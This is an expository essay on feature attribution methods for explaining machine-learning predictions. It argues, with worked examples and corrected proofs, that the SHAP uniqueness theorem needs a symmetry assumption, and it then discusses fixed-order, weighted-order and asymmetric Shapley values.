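# Must feature attribution methods other than Shapley values violate local accuracy or consistency?

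## The claim and the terms it uses

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of features (a patient's symptoms, the words of a review, the pixels of a photograph) and outputs a number, such as a probability or a credit score. An attribution method then gives each feature a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, mention dozens of such methods from the last decade. The methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. No one has a set of correct attributions to check the methods against, so theorists write down properties that a reasonable attribution ought to have and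 work out which methods have them.

The best-known result of this kind is a theorem by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They used it to support their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which takes its attributions from the Shapley value, a rule from the 1950s for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the rule to machine learning in papers of 2010 and 2014. Lundberg and Lee's new claim was that methods not based on Shapley values "violate local accuracy and/or consistency". Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus a baseline output. Consistency means, roughly, that a feature does not lose attribution if it matters more in a revised model.

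The conclusion is false as stated. Some methods other than Shapley values satisfy both local accuracy and consistency, because the theorem also requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee took to be redundant. Symmetry means that two features get the same attribution if adding either one always changes the model's output by the same amount, whichever other features are present. The conclusion is true of methods that satisfy symmetry and whose attributions depend on the model only through its coalition values, which are its outputs when different subsets of the features are present.

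### From a model to coalition values

To credit a feature, we need to know what the model would have output without it. Fisher gives a made-up medical example in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*. An analyst estimates a 0.98 probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 after learning that the worker has no dry cough, a fever, and a positive nasal swab. The analyst would have estimated 0.10 knowing none of these facts, 0.20 knowing only about the fever, 0.96 knowing only about the swab, and 0.99 knowing about both the fever and the swab. The fever's contribution therefore depends on what else the analyst knows. It raises the estimate by 0.10 if the analyst learns about it first, but by only 0.03 if the swab result is already known, because the estimate then has little room left to rise.

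The coalition value v(S) of a set of features S is the model's output when only the features in S are treated as present, minus its output when none are. "Coalition" is the game theory term for a group of players, which here are features. The marginal contribution of a feature i to a set S that does not contain it is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in v when i is added.

Few models accept missing values, so an absent feature needs a replacement value. The simplest source is a baseline, a reference input such as all zeros. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) writes the resulting output as f(x_S; x′_N∖S), where the features in S keep their values from the input x and all the others take theirs from the baseline x′. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, uses an average over possible inputs instead. Changing how absent features are handled can change every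 attribution.

A model with three features is small enough to work through by hand. Take

f = x1 + 2·x1·x2 + 3·x1·x2·x3,

with input (1,1,1) and baseline (0,0,0). Feature 1 has some effect by itself, feature 2 only in the company of feature 1, and feature 3 only when both others are there. The baseline output is 0, so each coalition value is simply the output with the absent features set to zero.

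| Features present | Input the model receives | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1,0,0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0,1,0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0,0,1) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1,1,0) | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | (1,0,1) | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (0,1,1) | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (1,1,1) | 6 |

A locally accurate method must therefore divide 6 units among the features. The division is open to argument because feature 2's marginal contribution depends on which other features are present: it is 0 to the empty set, 0 to feature 3 alone, 2 to feature 1 alone, and 5 to features 1 and 3 together.

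### Additive explanations

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, much simpler than the original, which stands in for it near a single input. Their class of additive feature attribution methods contains every method whose explanation has the form

g(z) = φ0 + Σ φi·zi.

Each zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. φi is the feature's attribution, and φ0 is a constant representing the output when no features are present. The mapping h_x turns each string of ones and zeros back into an input that the original model accepts. For example, LIME is a method that fits a linear model to the original model's outputs around one input. It divides a photograph into patches, and a 0 replaces a patch with an average of its neighbours.

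Lundberg and Lee place six existing methods in the class: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network. The last three methods already used Shapley's formula.

The definition requires only that an explanation consist of one number per feature plus a constant. It doesn't specify how to obtain the numbers or require g to match the model closely. With φ0 = 0 and attributions of 3, 2 and 1, g gives 6 at (1,1,1), which matches the example model. But it gives 5 at (1,1,0), where the model gives 3, and 3 at (0,1,1), where the model gives 0. No sum of this form can fully reproduce a model whose features interact, so one has to decide which sum to prefer.

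### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee's first property, local accuracy, is the requirement that g match the model at the input in question:

f(x) = φ0 + Σ φi·x′i,

where x′i is 1 if feature i is present in the input and 0 if it is missing (here x′ is a string of ones and zeros, no longer the baseline). When every feature is present, this comes down to Σ φi = v(all features). Game theorists call the property efficiency, and Sarpong and Commey list it as completeness.

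Lundberg and Lee's formula for local accuracy places no condition on the constant φ0. If φ0 could take any value, every set of attributions would satisfy local accuracy, since φ0 could be chosen to make up the difference. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, rules this out by fixing φ0 as the output with no features present. Lundberg and Lee plainly meant this too, because the regression they use to compute SHAP values enforces it.

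Missingness is the condition

x′i = 0 ⇒ φi = 0.

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the input, such as a test that nobody ran, get attribution zero. The input (1,1,1) has no missing features, so missingness doesn't constrain the attributions in the example. The property is easily confused with a rule about null features, which are present but make zero marginal contribution to every set. If the example model had a fourth input, x4 = 1, that its formula never used, zero would be the natural attribution for x4, but missingness would not require it because x4 is present. Lundberg and Lee note that all six methods in their class already satisfy missingness, which is why their conclusion names only the other two properties.

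Consistency compares two models, f and f′, at the same input:

if v′(S with i) − v′(S) ≥ v(S with i) − v(S) for every set S without i, then φi(f′) ≥ φi(f).

Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution to every set of other features is at least as large in the second model as in the first, its attribution in the second is not smaller. Raising the example model's last coefficient from 3 to 6 changes only v(123), the value of all three features together, which goes from 6 to 9. Each feature's marginal contribution to the other two grows by 3 and its other marginal contributions stay the same, so no attribution may fall. A method that returned (3, 2, 1) for the first model and (5, 4, 0) for the second would be locally accurate both times but would violate consistency, because feature 3's attribution falls from 1 to 0. Testing consistency therefore requires comparing two models,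 while a single prediction is enough to test local accuracy.

If a feature's marginal contributions are equal in the two models, the consistency inequality holds in both directions, so the feature's attributions must be equal too. For example, if x1 becomes 10·x1 in the example model, the new term involves only feature 1. The marginal contributions of features 2 and 3 don't change, so a consistent method must leave their attributions unchanged, however much feature 1's attribution increases. The game theorist Peyton Young, who used consistency in 1985 under the name strong monotonicity, had already observed this. Van Batenburg uses the observation to prove that a consistent method gives the same attributions to any two models with the same coalition values. Two such models can differ in their gradients, decision tree layout or network wiring, so a consistent method's attributions cannot depend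 on these. A method whose attributions depend on anything besides v therefore violates consistency as measured by those coalition values, so the corrected claim's condition of dependence on v alone adds no further restriction.

### The Shapley value

A feature's Shapley value is the marginal contribution it makes when it is added to the features before it, averaged with equal weight over all possible orders of the features. Three features, for example, have six possible orders.

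| Order of arrival | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the order 3, 1, 2, for example, feature 3 comes first and adds 0, feature 1 adds v(13) − v(3) = 1, and feature 2 adds v(123) − v(13) = 5. The Shapley values are (3, 2, 1), which sum to 6.

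The table shows why both properties hold. Local accuracy holds because each row adds up to 6, so the average does too. Consistency holds because each column contains one feature's marginal contributions, and if none of them falls when the model changes, their average cannot fall either. Neither argument requires the six orders to have equal weight, which raises a problem for the theorem.

Many orders put the same features ahead of i, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

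φi = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S without i, |S| is the number of features in S and M is the number of features overall. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. For M = 3 it is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one, and 1/3 for the set of two. Feature 1 therefore gets 1/3·1 + 1/6·3 + 1/6·1 + 1/3·6 = 3, as before.

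A quicker way to find the Shapley values for a model like this one is to split each product term equally among its features. The term x1 gives 1 to feature 1. The term 2·x1·x2 equals 2 at the input and gives 1 each to features 1 and 2, and 3·x1·x2·x3 gives 1 to each of the three. The totals are again 3, 2 and 1. The equal split works for the last term because, with a baseline of zeros, that term equals 3 when all its features are present and 0 otherwise. The last feature added therefore gets the whole 3, and each feature comes last in a third of the orders. The results for separate terms can be added because the Shapley value satisfies what Sundararajan and Najmi call linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model.

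### Theorem 1 and the missing condition

In Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee state, in substance, that exactly one explanation in the additive class has local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its attributions are the Shapley values. Their proof relies on Young's result that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a team's earnings that satisfies efficiency, strong monotonicity and symmetry. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy, and strong monotonicity to consistency. They called symmetry "redundant in this setting" and put the argument for that in the paper's supplementary material. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) had still listed symmetry as an assumption, along with efficiency and monotonicity.

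Symmetry is the condition

if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φi = φj.

No two features of the example model meet the premise of symmetry. Feature 1 alone is worth 1, while features 2 and 3 are each worth 0 alone. Features 2 and 3 differ once feature 1 is present, with v(12) = 3 and v(13) = 1. Symmetry still affects the answer (3, 2, 1) through simpler models. In the term 3·x1·x2·x3 taken alone, all three features are interchangeable, and the even split of that term depends on symmetry.

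Consistency does not imply symmetry. Van Batenburg and Fisher both trace the error to a step near the ninth numbered equation in the supplement's proof. That step exchanges two features and already relies on the kind of condition the proof is supposed to establish. Van Batenburg proves the full theorem with symmetry restored as an assumption.

His version applies symmetry and consistency only to features that are present in the input, because unrestricted symmetry can conflict with missingness and local accuracy. Suppose a model of two features outputs 0 with neither present, 1 with either alone and 2 with both, and only the first is present in the input. Missingness gives the second feature an attribution of 0, so unrestricted symmetry gives the first 0 too, but local accuracy requires the attributions to add up to 1. The restriction changes nothing when every feature is present, as in the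 example model.

The formula in Theorem 1 also contains a misprint, though correcting it does not supply the missing condition. The formula combines sets that include feature i with weights that belong to sets without it, so for the full set of three features the weight would contain (−1)!, which is undefined. In a case where the weights are defined, with two of three features present, van Batenburg gets attributions that add up to 1 when they should add up to 2. Fisher notes that Lundberg and Lee list the misprint in their errata.

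### Three questions in one claim

The sentence about other methods combines three questions that need separate answers. One is the mathematical question of whether the theorem is true, which van Batenburg settled with a counterexample and a corrected proof.

Whether a given method falls within the theorem's scope has to be decided case by case. Lundberg and Lee used the theorem to diagnose other methods. LIME's regression weights do not reproduce the Shapley values, so they inferred that LIME must break local accuracy or consistency. DeepLIFT is locally accurate and respects missingness, so they inferred that only Shapley values could make it consistent. Without symmetry these inferences do not follow, because a method that treats features unequally may depart from the Shapley values and keep both properties. To establish a violation, one has to show that the method satisfies symmetry or,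 better, find an actual prediction whose attributions do not add up or two models between which a feature's attribution moves the wrong way.

The theorem's scope also depends on the coalition values, v. Lundberg and Lee state their uniqueness result for a given mapping h_x, and two people who fill in absent features differently can both compute Shapley values and get different answers. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless for this reason. That seems too strong, since the corrected theorem still picks out one answer for each v, but "the Shapley value of this feature" is an incomplete description until someone specifies v. The theorem doesn't cover explanations that return something other than one number per feature.

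A uniqueness proof does not establish whether the two properties are worth having. Lundberg and Lee's evidence for that came from two small surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. In one, 30 people divided a sickness score of 2 between fever and cough, where either symptom alone would have scored 5. In the other, 52 people divided a profit of $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, where only the best score counted. Lundberg and Lee report that participants' answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

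The surveys support the theorem less than they seem to. Fever and cough are interchangeable in the first story, so every locally accurate method that satisfies symmetry assigns 1 to each, and the answers are not evidence for Shapley's rule over any other such method. The second story distinguishes better between rules, because the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while an equally simple rule would give the whole $5 to the best scorer. But neither survey asked anyone to compare two models, and consistency applies only to such comparisons.

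*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues that for Boolean classifiers, models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, there are arbitrarily many cases in which the SHAP scores "must be deemed unsatisfactory". It extends the argument to regression models, including those whose output can change only at a bounded rate. A reader may dispute its standard for a satisfactory score, but the scores it criticizes are Shapley values, which satisfy local accuracy and consistency for the coalition values used to compute them. If the criticism is right, a method can have both properties and still mislead its users.

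## Crediting features in one fixed order

The simplest method that contradicts the 2017 conclusion uses a single order of the features instead of an average over all orders. Pick an order, say 1, 2, 3, and keep to it for every model. Start from the baseline, add the features in that order, and credit each one with its marginal contribution to the features already there:

φi = v(Pi with i) − v(Pi),

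where Pi is the set of features ahead of i. In the example model, feature 1 gets v(1) = 1, feature 2 gets v(12) − v(1) = 2, and feature 3 gets v(123) − v(12) = 3. The Shapley values are (3, 2, 1), so this rule reverses the Shapley ranking. Each other order gives another rule of the same kind. Under the order 2, 3, 1, features 2 and 3 add nothing when they arrive, and feature 1 gets all 6 units.

Local accuracy holds because the sum telescopes. Each feature starts from the coalition value at which the previous one stopped, so everything cancels except the last value and the first, which is 0:

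[v(1) − 0] + [v(12) − v(1)] + [v(123) − v(12)] = v(123).

The same cancellation works for any number of features.

To satisfy missingness, the rule must also give a missing feature 0 and skip it in the order. If feature 2 were missing, the input would be (1,0,1) and the order would be 1, 3. The attributions would be 1, 0 and v(13) − v(1) = 0, which add up to the model's output of 1.

Consistency holds because φi is feature i's marginal contribution to the same set Pi in every model. If none of i's marginal contributions is smaller in a second model, φi isn't smaller either. For instance, raising the example model's last coefficient from 3 to 6 changes the attributions from (1, 2, 3) to (1, 2, 6).

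The argument depends on choosing the order without looking at the model. An analyst who always adds whichever remaining feature raises the output most gets attributions that are locally accurate but violate consistency. At input (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the model 2·x1 + x2 − x1·x2 has v(1) = 2, v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 2, so feature 1 goes first and gets 2. If the coefficient of x2 changes from 1 to 3, then v(2) = 3 and v(12) = 4, so feature 2 goes first. Feature 1's attribution drops to 1, even though its marginal contributions are still 2 to the empty set and 1 to feature 2.

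The fixed-order rule fails symmetry. In the term 3·x1·x2·x3 taken alone, the three features are interchangeable, yet the order 1, 2, 3 gives all the credit to the third. Breaking the example model into its terms shows that the rule differs from the Shapley values only in how it divides the credit for a product.

| Term | Order 1, 2, 3 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
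| 2·x1·x2 | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3·x1·x2·x3 | (0, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Whole model | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 2, 1) |

Many readers will feel that (1, 2, 3) is wrong for this model, because feature 1 gets a third of feature 3's attribution even though it adds at least as much to every set that either could join. When no other feature is present, feature 1 adds 1 and feature 3 adds 0. When feature 2 is present, feature 1 adds 3 and feature 3 still adds 0. The objection is reasonable, but it compares two features within one model, whereas consistency only compares a feature with itself across two models, and local accuracy concerns only the total.

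### Young's theorem and where it needs symmetry

Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, proved the result that Lundberg and Lee relied on. Applied to models, it covers rules that assign attributions to every possible set of coalition values for a given list of features. Any such rule that satisfies local accuracy, consistency and symmetry returns the Shapley values. Young was considering cost allocation, where the costs to be shared change over time and a party's bill should not fall because its contribution to the costs rose.

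Shapley's original 1953 characterization, as Sarpong and Commey set it out, consists of efficiency, symmetry, a zero for null features, and linearity. Young's theorem replaces the last two with consistency. The fixed-order rule satisfies every condition on both lists except symmetry, so neither theorem holds without it. The rule gives a null feature 0 wherever the feature stands in the order, and it satisfies linearity because marginal contributions add up when models are added together.

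The proof of Young's theorem uses the same breakdown into terms as the table above. For each non-empty set T of features, the unanimity game is worth 1 when all the members of T are present and 0 otherwise. With an input of ones and a baseline of zeros, it is the product of the features in T. Sarpong and Commey note that these games form a basis, which means that any coalition values can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of them, where the weights are called coefficients. The model need not contain any products. In Fisher's COVID-19 example, fever alone raises the estimate by 0.10, the swab alone by 0.86, and the two together by 0.89, so the coefficient for the pair is 0.89 − 0.10 − 0.86 = −0.07.

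Suppose a rule satisfies all three conditions. The proof proceeds by induction on the number of terms with non-zero coefficients.

If there are no such terms, v is 0 for every set. All the features are then interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal attributions, and local accuracy makes the total 0, so each feature gets 0. Even this step fails without symmetry. A rule could add 5 to feature 1's Shapley value and subtract 5 from feature 2's in every model. On the example model it would return (8, −3, 1). This rule is also locally accurate, since the total is still 6, and consistent, since adding the same constant in every model never reverses a comparison between models.

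Now suppose the theorem holds for every v with fewer terms than this one. If a feature is absent from at least one term, deleting all the terms that don't contain it gives a shorter v. The feature's marginal contributions stay the same, so by consistency its attribution does too. The theorem holds for the shorter v, so that attribution is the Shapley value.

This leaves only the features that appear in every term. If there is just one, it must get whatever remains, by local accuracy. If there are several, none of them adds anything until all the others are present, so they are interchangeable and, by symmetry, must get equal shares of the remainder. The Shapley values satisfy the same conditions, so they divide the remainder the same way, which completes the proof.

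In the example model, feature 3 appears only in 3·x1·x2·x3, so its attribution is the same as in that term alone, where symmetry gives each feature 1. Feature 2 appears only in 2·x1·x2 and 3·x1·x2·x3, so its attribution is the same as in the sum of those two terms, which is worth 5. Feature 3 again gets 1, and symmetry splits the remaining 4 equally between features 1 and 2 because both appear in both terms. Feature 2 therefore gets 2 in the full model, and feature 1 gets the remainder, 6 − 2 − 1 = 3.

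The proof used symmetry twice to split credit equally, each time on a simpler model formed by deleting terms. If fixed-order splits replace those two equal splits, the rest of the argument still works and uses consistency and local accuracy as before. Feature 3 gets 3 in the product term. In the two-term model, 2 units remain and feature 2 gets both. Feature 1 is left with 6 − 2 − 3 = 1, so the result is (1, 2, 3).

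### The exchange of features at equation 9

In the 2017 supplement, Lundberg and Lee try to derive symmetry from consistency. According to van Batenburg, the mistake comes right before equation 9, where they claim that swapping features i and j yields the result they need.

Swapping two interchangeable features is not enough to derive symmetry from consistency. Let i and j be interchangeable in some model, and make a second model by exchanging their roles. Because they are interchangeable, the second model has the same coalition values as the first. Consistency then implies that i has the same attribution in both models, and so does j. But symmetry requires i's attribution to equal j's. To derive that, we must also assume that when two features exchange roles, they exchange attributions.

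The added premise, anonymity, is that renaming the features renames the attributions and changes nothing else. Consistency doesn't imply anonymity, because the fixed-order rule is consistent but not anonymous. For example, exchanging features 1 and 3 in 3·x1·x2·x3 leaves the model unchanged. The rule returns (0, 0, 3) before and after, as consistency requires, but anonymity would require the 3 to move to feature 1.

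In *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, Fisher identifies anonymity as the hidden assumption at line 9 and notes that it is stronger than symmetry. Anonymity implies symmetry, since swapping two interchangeable features leaves the model unchanged, so their attributions must be equal. But symmetry does not imply anonymity. For example, a rule could return the Shapley values whenever some pair of features is interchangeable, and otherwise credit the features in the order 1, 2, 3. This rule satisfies symmetry because it uses the order only when no two features are interchangeable. On the example model, however, it returns (1, 2, 3), and swapping the names of features 1 and 3 would not swap their attributions, which violates anonymity.

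Young's theorem implies that this mixed rule violates consistency, since it is locally accurate and symmetric but doesn't always return the Shapley values. For example, the rule gives feature 3 a credit of 3 in the example model but 1 in the term 3·x1·x2·x3 alone, even though the feature's marginal contributions are the same in both. Among locally accurate and consistent rules, requiring either symmetry or anonymity leaves only the Shapley values. The supplement's argument could have supported a correct theorem if Lundberg and Lee had listed anonymity among the assumptions.

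### Three corrections and a repaired theorem

Sundararajan and Najmi published a counterexample in an appendix to their 2020 paper. Their model is x1·x2·x3, and all three features equal 1 in the input being explained. They use average predictions rather than a single baseline, with each feature independently equal to 1 with a small probability ε and to 0 otherwise. They report that the Shapley values are 1/3 each, while crediting the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives them 0, 0 and 1.

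The attributions approach those figures as ε shrinks. For ε = 0.01, the average prediction rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 when feature 1 becomes known, to 0.01 with feature 2, and to 1 with feature 3. The fixed-order attributions are 0.000099, 0.0099 and 0.99, while the Shapley values are 0.333333 each. This example uses average predictions, as SHAP does in Lundberg and Lee's definition, so the counterexample doesn't depend on replacing them with a baseline of zeros.

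Sundararajan and Najmi assert that the fixed-order rule has the required properties and leave the reader to check. Fisher proves this for any number of features and any order by writing out the telescoping sum, then extends the proof to weighted averages over orders. He discussed the comment with the SHAP paper's authors while writing it and thanks Lundberg in the acknowledgments, but this does not establish that Lundberg accepts the correction.

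Van Batenburg's counterexample has two features, with v(1) = v(2) = 1 and v(12) = 3. The model x1 + x2 + x1·x2 has these values at input (1,1) with a baseline of zeros. His rule starts with all the features present, removes them one at a time, and credits each with the drop in the output. Removing feature 1 first lowers the output from 3 to 1, and then removing feature 2 lowers it from 1 to 0, so the attributions are 2 and 1. Adding the features in the order 2, 1 would give the same attributions. The two features are interchangeable, and each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

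He then proves the repaired theorem, which restricts symmetry and consistency to the features present in the input. For a given way of filling in absent features, exactly one explanation satisfies these restricted conditions along with local accuracy and missingness, and its attributions are the Shapley values of the features present. He restricts consistency because missing features are supposed not to matter, so the model's behaviour with those features switched on should not decide whether the condition applies. The restricted version is a stronger requirement, because two models have to pass fewer comparisons before it applies to them.

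The proof restates the machine-learning problem as Young's. The features present in the input become the players, and the coalition values become the game. Because a consistent explanation depends only on the coalition values, it amounts to a rule for dividing the value of a game. Van Batenburg then matches his conditions to Young's one by one, and uniqueness follows from Young's theorem.

Young's theorem covers all games, and its proof moves from a given game to simpler ones, so games must also be translated into models. Van Batenburg builds a model for any game by setting the output at the input representing each coalition to that coalition's value. This works if different coalitions correspond to different inputs. With a single baseline, the condition fails when a feature's value equals its baseline value, because switching that feature on doesn't change the input. Sarpong and Commey's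 version of missingness covers this case by treating such a feature as missing and giving it an attribution of 0.

By October 2025, when van Batenburg finished his thesis, Google Scholar listed more than 29,000 citations of the 2017 paper. Sarpong and Commey still repeat the uncorrected theorem in their July 2026 survey, stating that local accuracy, missingness and consistency single out the Shapley value and citing the 2017 paper for the proof. But a few paragraphs earlier, they use symmetry to divide a unanimity game equally among its members, the step that those three conditions cannot supply.

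In 2016, when they still assumed symmetry, Lundberg and Lee warned that breaking any of their three conditions could cause confusing behaviour. Lee (2022) lists symmetry among the fairness axioms for the Shapley value, but does so in lecture slides introducing the game-theoretic background and does not retract the 2017 claim there.

### Should an explanation depend on the features' names?

Lundberg and Lee could reply that the missing condition, symmetry, is too obvious to state, since reordering the columns of a spreadsheet shouldn't change an explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi, who published the counterexample, call symmetry "a natural requirement with obvious justification". On this view, the fixed-order rule reveals a gap in the theorem's wording, but no sensible analyst would use the rule.

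Lundberg and Lee's survey about sickness scores gives this reply some support, since participants' answers agreed well with an equal split between fever and cough. Fever alone scores 5, but the two together score only 2, so crediting fever first would give fever 5 and cough −3. That split is hard to defend when the symptoms differ only in name.

The reply nonetheless relies on the assumption that feature names must not matter, and the theorem is false without it. Adding that assumption supports only a weaker conclusion, that a method that doesn't return the Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or symmetry. The analyst then has to ask which of the three a method violates and whether there was a good reason.

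There can be a good reason to choose a particular order, such as the order in which information is usually gathered. Fisher describes a doctor diagnosing a broken arm with a physical exam and an X-ray. The exam can change the doctor's estimate a lot if it comes first, but hardly at all after the X-ray. Doctors almost always do the exam first, but the Shapley value gives half the weight to the opposite order, so Fisher argues that it can understate what the exam contributes in practice.

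In the COVID-19 example, Fisher notes that staff rarely take a nasal swab before checking for cough and fever. Crediting the facts in the order cough, fever, swab gives −0.05 for the absence of a cough, 0.10 for the fever and 0.83 for the swab. The Shapley values are about −0.03, 0.07 and 0.84. Both sets add up to 0.88, the rise from the baseline estimate of 0.10 to the final 0.98. The fixed-order value for fever, 0.10, is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know how much fever checks add at the point when staff do them.

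The complaint about spreadsheets does not apply to this use of an order. If the hospital renames or rearranges its columns, the swab still comes last and every attribution stays with the same fact. But the rule does violate symmetry, because symmetry depends only on the coalition values, which don't include when anyone took a measurement. So the argument that names should not matter excludes alphabetical order and column order, but not clinical order. To get to the Shapley values, one needs the stronger premise that nothing outside the coalition values should matter.

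Fisher argues that this premise is easier to accept for teams than for models. If recruiting a team member costs money, one can subtract the cost from the team's earnings and then reasonably treat the order of recruitment as arbitrary. But the price of an X-ray can't be subtracted from a probability of fracture. The costs and habits that determine the order of measurement are not included in v, so a symmetric rule cannot take them into account.

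Where such knowledge is lacking, Fisher accepts equal weights as a reasonable default, for example when a developer is debugging a model and wants to look at it in several ways. Even then, a fixed order takes less computation because it needs only one more model output than there are features. For 20 features, that is 21 outputs, while an exact Shapley calculation from the formula uses 1,048,576. But two interchangeable features can get very different attributions under a fixed order, and a reader who doesn't know the order will take the difference for a fact about the model. Even a reader who knows the order learns only what each feature added in that order, and clinics do not examine every patient in the same sequence.

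## Weighted orders and grouped features

A clinic that examines people in several sequences can credit each finding with its average contribution, weighting each sequence by how often staff use it. In Fisher's COVID-19 example, suppose staff take the swab last for 90% of workers and first for the other 10%, and check for cough before fever half the time. The fever adds 0.10 when the swab comes last and an average of 0.04 when the swab comes first, so its weighted attribution is 0.9·0.10 + 0.1·0.04 = 0.094. The swab gets 0.833 and the absence of a cough gets −0.047. The three attributions still add up to 0.88.

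Game theorists call any such average a random-order value:

φi = Σ w(π) · [v(Pi with i) − v(Pi)],

where the sum runs over all orders π, and Pi is the set of features ahead of i in π. The weights w(π) are non-negative, add up to one, and stay the same for every model. Equal weights give the Shapley value, while putting all the weight on one order gives the fixed-order rule.

Fisher proves in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that every random-order value satisfies local accuracy and consistency. The earlier argument for the Shapley value still applies because it requires only that the weights be fixed, non-negative and add up to one.

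Negative weights would preserve local accuracy but could break consistency. Suppose the order 1, 2, 3 has weight 2 and the order 1, 3, 2 has weight −1. The example model's attributions are 2·(1, 2, 3) − (1, 5, 0) = (1, −1, 6), which still add up to 6. Raising the model's last coefficient from 3 to 6 increases feature 2's marginal contribution to features 1 and 3 together from 5 to 8 and leaves its other marginal contributions unchanged. Yet feature 2's attribution falls from −1 to 2·2 − 8 = −4.

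### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed using known causal relationships to choose the weights. Their "distal" scheme allows only orders in which every known cause comes before its known effects, and weights those orders equally. If feature 1 of the example model is known to cause the other two, only the orders 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 remain. Averaging their attributions, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 5, 0), gives (1, 3.5, 1.5). If feature 2 is also known to cause feature 3, only the first order remains. If no causal relationships are known, all six orders count equally and the result is the Shapley value.

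The "proximate" scheme instead puts effects before their causes. With feature 1 last, the example model's attributions are (6, 0, 0). Feature 1's attribution for the same model can therefore be 1, 3 or 6, depending on whether it must come first, can come anywhere or must come last.

Frye and colleagues object to requiring symmetry when features carry the same information. They compute v by averaging the model's output over inputs that agree with the known features, so knowing one feature also gives information about others. Two features are then interchangeable if they are equally informative about the model's output, whatever else is known. This usually happens because each feature determines the other. If one also causes the other, an analyst may want to give the cause all the credit, but symmetry requires an equal split.

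Frye and colleagues tried this on census data, with a neural network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of eight other features, including education and marital status. This keeps one in 495 of the possible orders. Averaged over the data, sex had a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value of any feature. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and under the causal order it gets credit for the information it carries about them.

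This means that sex was informative about income before the later features were known, not that the network used sex directly more than any other feature. An analyst who wants to know whether sex affects a prediction beyond its influence on, say, occupation has to put occupation first. Frye and colleagues use a variant of the proximate scheme this way to test for unfair discrimination. Under their criterion, a sensitive attribute may influence the output only through features that the analyst has accepted as legitimate.

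Unequal weights are therefore justified when the question supplies an order, as the hospital's question about fever checks did. Causal order suits a question about the total influence of a root cause. Fisher also suggests ordering features by how much they cost to measure, and Frye and colleagues apply the method to time series, where the readings arrive in sequence. The analyst need not know the full order. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) accepts a partial causal order, in which features can be tied.

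### When a root cause loses credit

Moving feature 1 to the front cut its attribution from 3 to 1, which is odd for a method meant to favour root causes. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, explain that within each order, the feature added last gets the whole effect of an interaction. Being added first raises a feature's attribution when the others repeat its information, because it gets the credit for what they share. It lowers the attribution when features are worth more together than separately, as in the product terms of the example model.

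In one of the paper's examples, X1 and X2 are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the target is T = (2·X1 + 2·X2)². Each feature's credit is the amount of the target's variance it explains when it is added. The total variance is 128. In the order X1, X2, X1 explains 32 and X2 explains the other 96, so X2 gets three times the credit of X1 even though the formula is symmetric in the two features. For T = X1·X2, X1 alone explains none of the variance, so the same order gives X2 all the credit.

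The same thing can happen when there is a real causal link. Kelen and colleagues let X2 = X1 + 2Y, where Y is an unobserved standard normal draw, and T = (X1 + X2)². X1 then causes X2, but it again gets a quarter of the credit. They conclude that asymmetric Shapley values are not always reliable for tracing root causes. They are concerned with telecommunications, where a base station's configuration affects load and interference, then the quality of the radio channel, and eventually the user's experience. An engineer looking for the setting at fault could blame channel quality instead.

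A defender of asymmetric values can reply that 32 correctly measures how much X1 explains by itself. I think that's right, but the engineer wanted to know how much of the problem would not have arisen without X1. Asymmetric values don't measure that, and neither does the Shapley value, which splits the interaction evenly by convention. Kelen and colleagues accept that such interactions can't be cleanly credited to any one feature.

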